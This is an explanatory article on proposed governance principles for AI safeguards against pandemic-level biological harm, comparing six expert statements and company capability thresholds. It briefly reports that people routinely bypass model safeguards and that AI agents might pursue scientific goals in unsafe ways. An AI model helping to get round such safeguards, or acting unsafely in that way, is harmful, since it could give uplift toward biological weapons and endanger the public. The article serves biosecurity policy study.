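# Governance principles for AI model safeguards against pandemic-level biological harms

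## What the safeguards are meant to prevent

Governance principles for AI model safeguards are proposals for keeping advanced AI from helping anyone cause a pandemic. Scientists, AI companies and governments have all put some forward. The proposals cover what the people who build and host AI models should do once those models become good enough at biology to be dangerous if misused.

The principles cover two kinds of AI model. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as genetic sequences or protein structures, and is used for tasks in the life sciences. A safeguard is any measure by the developer or host that hinders harmful use of either kind of model or makes it easier to detect, such as blocking certain requests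 or checking users' identities.

Proposals usually tie safeguards to a capability of concern, meaning a specific thing a model can do that could materially help cause pandemic-level harm. Some also set a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of capability at which stronger safeguards are required. To assess a model's capability, evaluators look for uplift, or how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) defines uplift more narrowly, as the measurable increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm.

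The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes biosecurity, which means preventing people from creating, acquiring or releasing harmful agents deliberately or without authority, from biosafety, which means preventing accidental exposure or release in legitimate research. Most AI safeguards fall under biosecurity, although an outbreak would spread the same way whether it began deliberately or by accident.

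### Pandemic-level harm

Pandemic-level harm is harm from a biological agent that spreads widely among people, animals or plants. Many proposals use the looser term "high-consequence" to mean much the same thing.

The 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo falls outside the definition. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas on three commuter rail lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Sarin is a chemical that victims could not pass on to others, so the toll depended on how much gas the cult released and how many people were near it. Anthrax, a bacterial disease, is similar in that it hardly ever spreads from person to person.

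A contagious agent can spread far beyond the people first infected. If each infected person infects R others on average, one case leads to Rⁿ new cases in the nth round of infection. With R at 2, there are 1,024 new cases in the tenth round and more than a million in the twentieth. Growth slows only as immunity, treatment or changed behaviour pushes R down, and the outbreak shrinks once R falls below 1. The number of people infected on the first day matters far less than how long R stays above 1. A safeguard that stops nine attempts in ten would therefore help a good deal against local attacks but might do too little against a contagious agent, because one success could start a pandemic.

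Steph Guerra, who heads the work on AI and biology at the US research organisation RAND, described the scale of past disease outbreaks in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). COVID-19 killed about 7 million people by the confirmed count. The influenza of 1918 infected roughly a third of the world's population and killed an estimated 50 to 100 million in less than two years. Smallpox killed 300 to 500 million in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. According to Guerra, these diseases all spread fast, killed many of those they infected and often reached populations with no immunity. Her team plans for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. That threshold is rough, because estimates of COVID-19 deaths based on excess mortality are much higher than 7 million. The 1918 pandemic reaches it only when compared with the confirmed count.

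Most AI work in biology has no bearing on harm of this size. In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, proposed a definition of "chem-bio AI models". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepted most of it in its *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024), but warned that the definition covered a broad range of models, not all of which could enable pandemic-scale harm or would need safety measures. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), several of them at the same centre, argued that evaluators should prioritise high-consequence capabilities.

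### General-purpose models, biological models and agents

Frontier models are trained on vast amounts of text, including scientific papers, and answer questions asked in plain language. They can explain a published method, list likely reasons why an experiment failed, or write a step-by-step plan for a project. In 2024, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory began to measure this kind of help from OpenAI's GPT-4o on routine laboratory tasks, such as keeping cells alive in culture and separating the parts of a sample in a centrifuge (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*).

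Biological AI models usually take in and produce biological data. AlphaFold, the best known, predicts the shape into which a protein folds from the protein's sequence. Its developers trained it on the experimentally determined structures of about 200,000 proteins, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Other models generate a protein or a stretch of DNA that may have a shape or function the user specifies. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two genome models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design whole genomes, 16 of which became working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The scientists still had to build and test the designs to learn which worked.

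Biological models are also numerous and scattered, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

The usual form of this distinction comes from Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). Sandbrink argued that language models make existing knowledge and capabilities accessible to more people, which mainly increases the number who could attempt to cause harm. He also argued that biological design tools could extend what skilled people can do, making the worst possible harm more severe.

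That division has become harder to keep since developers began to build agents. An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, which it can operate through many steps with little supervision. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes agents that can run bioinformatics software, analyse biological data and assist with literature reviews, some of them built on general-purpose models with no special training in biology. Users of a biological model used to need the skills to install it, prepare the input and interpret the output, but an agent can now do much of that work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, found in its review of the field for spring 2026 that agentic coding tools had matured in ways that lower the barriers to computational biology.

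The same development helps medicine. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its general-purpose model Claude had designed protein binders against 14 targets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen molecule, and finding one is an important step in developing some drugs. This is Anthropic's account of its own model, but it shows why separate rules for "chatbots" and "design tools" may leave a gap between them. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) notes a similar gap in risk assessments, which have primarily tested language models or biological models in isolation, while biosecurity researchers expect agents to let a much wider range of people use biological models.

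### Dual use, and how scientists governed it before AI

Biology is a dual-use field, meaning the same knowledge, materials and techniques can serve good or harmful ends. A vaccine designer needs to know which parts of a virus the immune system recognises and how changing them affects immunity, and the same knowledge would be useful to someone who wanted a virus to escape immunity. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, told The Irish Times that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. A developer therefore cannot remove a model's dangerous biological knowledge without losing some that is useful. Whether an answer is dangerous depends largely on who is asking, for what purpose and in how much detail.

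Scientists faced this problem long before AI models could do any biology. At Asilomar in California in 1975, biologists agreed on conditions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, with stricter containment for riskier work. In 2004, a committee of the US National Academies under the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review because of what their results could make possible, including experiments that would make an agent more transmissible. A 2018 Academies report offered a framework for ranking concerns about synthetic biology. Codes of conduct, such as the ten principles of the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, address individual scientists. The Global Health Security Agenda's *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes the aim of the Tianjin guidelines as preventing misuse of research without hindering its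 benefits.

The US government added its own rules, mostly as conditions on research it funds. After a dispute over two influenza studies in 2011 and 2012, it required funders and universities to review certain dual-use projects. From 2014 to 2017 it paused new funding for some experiments that might have made particular viruses more dangerous, then replaced the pause with case-by-case review. In May 2025 Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, called for a new policy to replace the existing one. Pannu and colleagues want AI governance to draw on decades of experience in reducing pandemic-scale research risks. AI governance can easily adopt the practice of singling out a few kinds of work by their possible consequences. The review process is harder to adapt because it depends on a known laboratory with a written proposal and a funder who can refuse,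 whereas an AI company may have millions of users and know little about most of them.

### The path from intention to harm

Broadly, a person who wants to cause an outbreak must make a plan, acquire knowledge and materials, work in a laboratory, and then use the agent. RAND's analysts examined what different kinds of attacker could do at each step "from ideation to weaponization", according to *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary published by Homeland Security News Wire. Most attempts would presumably fail at some step, and a safeguard is useful if it makes failure more likely or discovery earlier.

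An AI model could make the most difference in work that consists of information. Guerra identifies three types of danger: a model could lower the barriers to acquiring a weapon, help someone get past the controls on materials, or contribute to a biological design that does not exist in nature. According to RAND (2026), the barriers to acquiring a weapon are technical, operational and motivational. Technical barriers concern knowledge and skill. Operational barriers arise because a group has to organise the work, and motivational barriers because its members have to believe that the attempt is worth making. A model that made a hopeless plan look feasible could strengthen that belief even if it taught them little biology.

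A model cannot supply everything needed to cause biological harm. In *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, Harvard's Belfer Center lists laboratories, trained personnel, specialised equipment, DNA suppliers and experimental validation as remaining barriers, but judges that they are weakening. Some of the skill is tacit, learned through years of practice and seldom written down. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment may replace part of that experience, which makes the boundary between information and physical work uncertain. The Belfer Center considers this lowering of barriers the most immediate risk and AI-assisted pathogen design the gravest in the long term.

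Specialists disagree about how much weight the physical barriers should carry. Some biologists hold that virus design is so difficult that AI will add nothing to what the best human experts can do, and that malicious actors could not assemble enough of those experts anyway. Others predict that AI will invent a virus capable of ending civilisation. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, rejects both positions. It argues that AI tools already surpass experts at certain design tasks and let moderately skilled people do more with existing viruses, but that the tools cannot invent a virus from nothing and their users still depend on the biological supply chain. If that is right, blocking help from a model and controlling physical materials complement rather than replace each other. How much a model helps has to be tested by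 experiment, which a later section discusses.

What safeguards can prevent also depends on the attacker. RAND argues that a lone individual with few resources may give up if they can't get information or materials. A state programme or a well-funded group can find other ways to get both, so RAND would rely more on making attacks require more resources and attackers more likely to be caught. Model safeguards alone are therefore most promising against people who lack expertise and have no one else to ask.

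### The Paris session of February 2025

These concerns featured in an event held alongside the AI Action Summit, the international meeting that France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. On the second day, the École normale supérieure (ENS), a Paris university, held a two-hour session on AI in the life sciences. The programme, ENS's *Realizing the Transformative Power of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), is subtitled "Priorities for Safety & Security" and lists no convener other than ENS. It announced nine people, two of them from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security: Tom Inglesby and Anita Cicero, both of whom co-wrote the papers by Pannu and colleagues.

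The other speakers came from several sides of the debate. They included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers; Catherine Régis of Canada's AI safety institute; Friederike Grosse-Holz of the European Commission's AI Office; and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. The programme also listed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute; and Sophie Peresson, whose affiliation it gave as the university Sciences Po.

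According to second-hand accounts, the session included a call for guiding principles on governance and model safety, informed by scientific experts and industry, to prevent high-consequence biological harms. The programme lists only the title, time and speakers, so it is unclear how the call was worded or how many of the nine speakers supported it.

NTI and RAND held a separate event at the same summit, chaired by Jaime Yassif of NTI and Sella Nevo of RAND. It brought together policymakers, AI developers, biosecurity experts and staff of the government AI safety institutes. NTI (2025) reported that one aim was a shared framework for the thresholds at which AI development presents unacceptable biological risk, and that participants stressed the need for technical experts to agree on such red lines and for policymakers to back them. Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025) later published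 the proceedings as *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*.

The Paris summit offered little support for binding commitments. Sixty participants signed its closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused (Torchio, *The Paris Summit*, European Policy Centre, 2025). A year later, before the next summit in New Delhi, Butchello, a programme officer at NTI, wrote that the intersection of AI and biology was still not getting the attention it needed.

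## The main sets of proposed principles

Six texts published between March 2024 and June 2026 address many of the same issues as the Paris call. In the earliest, protein designers made promises about their own work. In the other five, experts ask governments, AI companies or a loosely defined "international community" to act. None is legally binding.

### A pledge by protein designers

In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety. Discussions there and afterwards led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), dated 8 March. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reported that the first signatories were more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries. A week after publication the document had 154 signatories from 28 countries,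 according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024). The vaccine funder CEPI later reported more than 250 from over 30 countries in *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness*.

The signatories include the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. GeekWire noted that researchers at Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaFold, were not among the early signers. A company spokesperson pointed to Google's own AI principles instead.

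The signatories believe current protein-design tools do far more good than harm, but later ones may need more active risk management. DailyAI's *Researchers create voluntary safety rules for AI protein design* (2024) lists their shared values as safety, security, equity, international collaboration, openness, responsibility and research for the benefit of society. Some of these can conflict, for example when publishing a model in the interest of openness could weaken security. The signatories would restrict access where a risk remains unresolved, according to The Decoder.

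Signatories promise to avoid research that is likely to do more harm than good or enable misuse, to review the safety of their models before release, and to report worrying research practices. They also promise to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that follow the industry's standard for synthesis screening, the checks that sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA run on orders and customers. The last promise is the easiest to verify, because a laboratory's invoices show where its DNA came from. The others depend on judgement, and each signatory carries them out as they think appropriate.

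Specialists in biomolecular design and biosecurity policy met in January 2025 to build on the pledge. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* sets out the actions they recommended to scientists, policy staff and funding bodies.

### Appeals to governments

NTI runs the AIxBio Global Forum, a meeting place for scientists, companies and policymakers. ("AIxBio" is shorthand for the combination of AI and biology.) The forum's statement, dated 17 July 2025, appeared with more than 35 signatories (NTI 2025), and NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* now lists 43. They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers; Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand; Anjali Gopal of Anthropic; James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which sells synthetic DNA; Jonas Sandbrink; and Steph Guerra. All signed as individuals, and their employers did not endorse the text.

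Most of the statement describes the danger. The signatories share Sandbrink's two concerns about wider access and worse possible harm, and add that AI could weaken defences such as disease surveillance, medical countermeasures and synthesis screening. Weaker defences would make biological weapons look more useful, which could tempt more people to try them. The signatories also worry that AI agents could pursue a scientific goal in unexpected and unsafe ways, even without a malicious user. They think AI could, within a few years, make it feasible to design pathogens worse than those in nature if guardrails do not keep up, though they call the timeline uncertain.

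They ask, in one sentence, for governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on governance mechanisms and technical guardrails. NTI published its own, more specific recommendations in *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. It wants governments and private funders to pay for research on guardrails for biological AI tools, and life-science funders to consider biosecurity when awarding grants. It also wants governments to spread good practices as they emerge, through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. These recommendations show only NTI's position, because the 43 people did not sign them.

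The most detailed requests came from a dialogue that is mainly about military AI. INHR, an organisation registered in the United States with a branch in Geneva, runs it with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The participants come from 13 countries, including China, India, Russia and the United States, and some are retired generals and diplomats. A working group on AI and biology first met in May 2024 and consulted experts in Geneva and Shanghai during 2025. This led to INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (December 2025), which makes 20 recommendations. INHR presented them on 12 December at an event advertised as *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity & Recommendations for Governments* (2025).

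Fourteen organisations endorsed the December version of INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*. Four have a base in China, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre and the policy group Concordia AI. The others include the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the United Services Institution of India and St Petersburg State University. An undated version, probably later because it corrects an error in the December text, makes the same recommendations and has 15 endorsers. It drops St Petersburg State University without explanation and adds Pour Demain, based in Belgium and Switzerland, and AI Safety Asia, in Hong Kong. CNAS experts helped draft the recommendations, but CNAS never endorses such documents as an institution. INHR cautions that the text does not necessarily reflect every participant's views.

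INHR addresses governments only. The recommendations cover highly capable models, both general-purpose and biological, and only harms that could have a global impact. Several concern testing:

- Governments should work with companies on standards for safety evaluations before deployment, and on scaling policies tied to capability thresholds. For biological AI models, risk assessment could start before development.
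- Governments should be able to "red-team" models themselves, which means attacking them to find dangerous capabilities, and then to "blue-team" them, which means fixing what the attackers found.
- Testers should not confirm a danger by making the dangerous thing in a laboratory. They should use safe proxy experiments where necessary.
- Evaluations should cover models together with robotics and other tools, because testing each model alone could miss what a combination can do.

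Beyond testing, INHR wants each government to name an official contact point for AI and biological risks. It wants synthesis screening to cover DNA manufacturers, their customers and the makers of desktop synthesis machines. It also suggests that the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, might gain a mechanism for giving member states scientific advice on AI.

### Three statements from 2026

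NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) wrote the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* together and issued it in February 2026. Its call for cooperation against misuse by non-state actors is often credited to NTI alone. According to NTI, the statement grew out of "Track II" talks in Beijing in November 2025, in which experts met without representing their governments. The two chairs signed it: Jaime Yassif, then a vice president of NTI, and Dai Huaicheng, CACDA's secretary-general. They addressed it to the international community and named no particular government.

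Only two of the seven calls mention AI, one for joint assessment of emerging biological risks and the other for investment in technical guardrails. NTI and CACDA also want mandatory synthesis screening, jointly developed standards for the oversight of dual-use research, and training for future biosecurity specialists. They also say nobody should ever create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. The focus on non-state actors probably made agreement easier, since neither side had to discuss the other's government laboratories, but it also means the statement has little bearing on state weapons programmes.

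Scientists from China and the West made more forceful demands that April. The computer scientists Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. Participants in the fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, drafted and signed a consensus statement. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) provides the Chinese and English texts on its page *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The statement is addressed to states, above all the United States and China, although many of its recommendations are for developers.

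About half of the document concerns cyberattacks, which the signatories expect to do serious damage sooner than biological misuse. On biology, they call the safeguards inside current models fragile and say that people routinely bypass them. They want developers to remove dangerous material from training data, train models to refuse harmful requests, monitor for misuse, and run trusted-access programmes, in which companies relax some restrictions for vetted users. They also say that only validated users should have access to high-consequence biological capabilities and datasets until society's other defences improve.

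This is hard to reconcile with releasing open weights, which means publishing a model's learned parameters for anyone to download. The signatories recommend filtering the training data of such models but admit that filtering alone is not a durable solution. In the biology section, they do not ask developers to withhold the weights.

They are also stricter about cyber than about biology. For cyber capabilities, they want governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where warranted, a delay. They would put these thresholds into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They propose no compact for biology, but want leading AI countries to build their own capacity to measure uplift and authorities to get early access to models that might provide a great deal of it. The signatories do not explain the difference. They may think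 cyber is more urgent, since they expect some state-level attack capabilities to reach people with minimal resources within a year.

The Asilomar Principles cover nuclear as well as biological weapons. They came out of a conference of more than 100 experts that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies held at Asilomar on 8 and 9 April 2026. The conference secretariat adopted the principles based on the discussions, and they were published on 18 June as *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). The participants did not sign the principles and should not all be counted as endorsers.

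All seven principles contain the word "must". For instance, AI must protect human survival, and AI governance must be globally inclusive. Under the fourth, which is the most relevant to model safeguards, frontier developers should assess new capabilities before release, work out whether these lower practical barriers to weapons, and support stronger oversight as risks rise. The sixth contains an idea missing from the other texts, that whoever restricts access to dangerous capabilities should also try to reduce the incentives to seek them. The organisers' accompanying article, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), proposes a standing forum where developers and outside security experts would decide together which capabilities need scrutiny or limits. It argues that companies tend to notice new capabilities first,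 but that weapons experts are better placed to judge the danger.

### The texts compared

| | Protein designers (2024) | AIxBio Global Forum (2025) | INHR (2025) | NTI and CACDA (2026) | IDAIS London (2026) | Asilomar Principles (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | AI for protein design | AI that helps engineer living systems | Highly capable general-purpose and biological models; harms with global impact | Misuse of biotechnology by non-state actors, with or without AI | Frontier AI; cyber and biological misuse by non-state actors | AI in nuclear and biological security |
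| **Testing before release** | Safety review by developers | No specific request | Evaluation standards; government red-teaming | Joint risk assessments, but no model tests | National testing capacity; early access for authorities | Developers assess new capabilities |
| **Release of weights** | No separate rule; restrict access where risks are unresolved | Not mentioned | Consider limits for some models | Not mentioned | Filter training data | Not mentioned |
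| **Access for scientists** | Openness as a value | Not mentioned | No scheme for vetted users | Not mentioned | Validated users only, for high-consequence capabilities | Benefits for all; no scheme |
| **Synthesis screening** | Buy only from sellers that screen | Named only as a defence at risk | Cover makers, customers and desktop machines | Mandatory, in line with domestic law | Comprehensive and mandatory | Not mentioned |
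| **Mandatory or voluntary** | Voluntary | Not specified | Consider mandates | Mandatory for screening only | Mandatory for screening; legal compact for cyber | "Must" throughout, but no legal instrument |
| **International machinery** | Collaboration as a value | Engagement, but no body | Scientific advice for the weapons convention; contact points; threat-sharing | Joint assessments and standards; further talks | Coordination led by the US and China | Alignment with existing treaties; further Asilomar work |

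The texts agree most on synthesis screening. Four of the six recommend it, and two of those would make it mandatory. It is probably the easiest measure to agree on because many sellers already screen and it doesn't require any AI developer to hold back a model. Four texts also recommend assessing a model's dangers before release, but they differ on whether the developer or a government should do it.

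This agreement is weaker evidence of a broad consensus than it looks, because many of the same people and organisations were involved. Bengio and Yao helped found the London dialogues and signed the forum's statement. Yassif signed both the forum's statement and the one with CACDA. Five organisations that endorsed INHR's list, including Johns Hopkins, Concordia AI and the Tianjin centre, had someone among the forum's signatories. The texts still show that specialists from China and the United States can endorse the same requests, which matters more than the number of documents.

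### Firm and soft wording

INHR recommends that governments "consider the following measures", so even the firmest items on its list are suggestions. Governments should "create or designate" a contact point, "establish" screening policies and "develop" information sharing. On open weights, they should only "consider under what circumstances" regulation might be appropriate, and then "consider whether and how" to limit access to certain models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. They should also "consider the utility" of mandates where competition keeps companies from adopting good practice voluntarily.

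INHR uses softer verbs for the policies that would impose the greatest burdens. Limits on open weights would restrict academic laboratories and companies that publish their models, and mandates would restrict everyone. The participants may have disagreed on these points, but this is an inference, because INHR does not describe its internal debates. The wording does allow both supporters and opponents of limits on open weights to endorse the recommendation, since a government could look into such limits, reject them and still have followed it.

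Other phrases are similarly loose. NTI and CACDA want mandatory screening "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices". This lets China and the United States each keep its own system, but a buyer refused by a strict seller could order from a country with looser rules. INHR's sixth recommendation would "require" that safety evaluations become "regularized", but it doesn't specify who must run them or how often. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to prevent the use of AI to create bioweapons, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. On that point the executives were more direct than INHR's experts, who only asked governments to consider mandates.

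None of the six texts sets a numerical threshold that would trigger a duty, such as a death toll, a test score or an amount of computing power. None names an enforcer. INHR's national bodies are contact points, and the "relevant authorities" in the London statement could be any agency. Several texts ask for public money or incentives, but none estimates what testing would cost or how much legitimate research would suffer, and none specifies who should pay for a delayed release.

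### Whether such texts are too vague to matter

Critics raised this objection soon after the protein designers published their pledge. *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, a news item from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, said the commitments contained many general principles but relatively few concrete actions. It also suggested that they might reassure the public and "forestall onerous regulations". If so, a vague pledge could be worse than none, because it would reduce the pressure on governments to regulate without changing what laboratories do.

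Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins, one of the signatories, made a related criticism. She and her co-authors argued in *Science* in August 2024 that the commitments were important but not sufficient. They pointed out that society does not rely on voluntary commitments alone for other dangerous biological work, such as research with live Ebola virus (Pillay, 2024, *AI Could One Day Engineer a Pandemic, Experts Warn*).

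People often argue that shared definitions have to come first. A government cannot punish a company for releasing a model with a "capability of concern" until that term is defined, and countries cannot coordinate their rules if they mean different things by the same words. This argument has some merit. INHR notes in its glossary that many terms in the field have no globally agreed definition. The London statement also differs between its English version and its official Chinese translation. The English says that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The definitions of a non-state actor differ as well. The Chinese definition depends on whether a government authorised the actor, while the English one depends on whether the actor is non-governmental and has the intent and capacity to misuse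 AI. A private hacking group working on a government's orders might therefore fall under the English definition but not the Chinese.

The reply would be more convincing if these texts supplied the definitions. INHR's glossary defines four terms: biological AI model, biosafety, biosecurity and general-purpose AI model. Two of the definitions come from World Health Organization guidance and one from the EU's AI Act. The glossary doesn't define "capability of concern" or "high-consequence", the terms that determine when a safeguard is due. None of the six texts sets a deadline for defining them.

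Some duties do not need a shared definition of catastrophe. The protein designers' promise about buying DNA relies on an industry standard that already existed. INHR's request for national contact points is just as easy to check, because a government has either named one or not. Definitions also do not have to be international from the start. Cicero and her co-authors suggested that regulators begin with two kinds of biological model: those trained with very large amounts of computing power, and those of any size trained on especially sensitive data that is not widely available. According to Pillay, they thought that the countries with the most advanced AI should put effective evaluations first, even if that meant less international uniformity.

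The objection therefore applies to most of what the six texts say on AI models, but not to synthesis screening and a few administrative steps. The need for definitions explains why experts from rival countries could not agree on a threshold, but not why they set no timetable for agreeing on one.

Smaller groups have since taken up some of the technical work. NTI and Concordia AI have launched a working group on biological evaluations, with technical input from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its members come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that develop or run these evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum has worked on thresholds, and the research centre GovAI has recommended ways to judge safeguards. NTI has also proposed a managed-access framework that would limit the riskier biological AI models to validated users.

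## Which biological capabilities should trigger safeguards

Researchers at Johns Hopkins and three other US universities have tried to supply the definition that the six texts lack. They want evaluators to focus on the few AI capabilities that might lead to a pandemic, rather than on biological capabilities in general. AI companies also tie safeguards to particular capabilities, but they mainly ask whether a model could help someone with little training make a weapon.

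### From dual-use research to AI capabilities

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, started from the kinds of laboratory work that US policy on dual-use research already singled out for review. For each kind, the researchers asked what an AI model would have to do to speed the work up, simplify it or replace it. This gave them seven categories of concern, covering models that could help someone:

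- make a pathogen or toxin more harmful
- undermine immunity or vaccines without a medical or agricultural reason
- make an agent resist treatment or escape detection
- make an agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- change which hosts or tissues an agent can infect
- make a population more susceptible to an agent
- recreate an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, the later journal version by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, pairs each category with examples of what AI might do. It reports that scientists had fully achieved and validated only one example, in the immunity category.

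The list of capabilities includes no pathogens. Regulators have often used lists of dangerous organisms because they make rules easy to follow. Pannu and colleagues consider these lists useful for controlling access to physical samples but think they suit AI badly. Biologists increasingly use parts of one organism to give another new traits, so a model could contribute to something dangerous without involving any listed pathogen. A list can also make people less watchful for new dangers.

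Some of the seven categories have higher priority than others. In 2024 the US government reserved its highest tier of review for experiments that could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential, whichever pathogen they started from. Pannu and colleagues propose testing AI models for the corresponding capabilities first. To identify these priority capabilities, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asks whether a model could make it much easier to bring back a dangerous virus that is extinct or survives only in laboratories, and whether it could substantially help someone create a new variant, or an entirely new agent, that could start a pandemic. Both questions apply whatever the user intends, so they cover accidents as well as attacks.

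### The argument for a narrow scope

Pannu and colleagues argue for focusing safeguards on contagious agents, partly because only these can keep spreading. Each capability needs its own test, and the biologists who could design one are scarce and needed for other work. Broad restrictions would also slow protective research, including work on vaccines. Governments have always found it difficult, legally and practically, to restrict scientific information, so Pannu and colleagues want them to use "a scalpel rather than an ax".

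The researchers softened this position between the two versions of their paper. In 2024 they called it infeasible to test models for every possible accident or misdeed, and said that trying would sacrifice too much knowledge and preparedness. In the journal version they call it a significant challenge and say that all seven categories warrant assessment, starting with pandemic capabilities. The later wording is easier to defend because it sets priorities without permanently exempting anything. They acknowledge that even this order departs from traditional biosafety practice, which focuses more on smaller but more common accidents.

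### How a capability threshold works

A list of capabilities becomes a rule only when it specifies the response each one requires. Anthropic calls the thresholds and safeguards in its original safety policy "if-then" commitments. Such a commitment needs a threat scenario, a capability that would make the scenario possible, a test for that capability, and a safeguard that is required once a model has the capability.

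The "High" threshold for biology in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a threat scenario, a capability, tests, and required safeguards. In the scenario, terrorists without government backing attack more often, using known biological or chemical agents. A model has the capability if it gives "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. OpenAI tests models for related knowledge and skills. If it decides a model has reached High, it must secure the model during development and have strong safeguards against misuse before release.

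OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route from AI to the harm, and a way to measure the capability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be a harm that people could not already cause without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A pandemic would easily meet the severity criterion, but a large chemical attack could meet it too.

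The test is the part most open to error, as a recent OpenAI release shows. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations can use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer requests. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.3% when refusals did not count as correct answers. Since the weights are identical, the gap shows how far refusals can lower a model's score without changing its underlying knowledge.

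OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% by this method, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as an indication of High capability. After this adjustment, it passed the indicative threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI rated it High. Test conditions can also affect scores. On the same day, OpenAI lowered one of GPT-6 Astra's biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2% because the original run had used web search and the comparison models' runs had not. A difference like that could change a model's rating if its score is near a cut-off.

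### What the industry agrees on

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares the policies of six members as they stood in May 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six had a version of a threshold the Forum calls "non-expert uplift". A model crosses it if the model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources.

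The companies agree less on what these words mean. None of them says exactly how much help is "significant", and the Forum accepts that developers have to use their own judgement. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people had the required background, that would be either a hundred potential attackers or a million.

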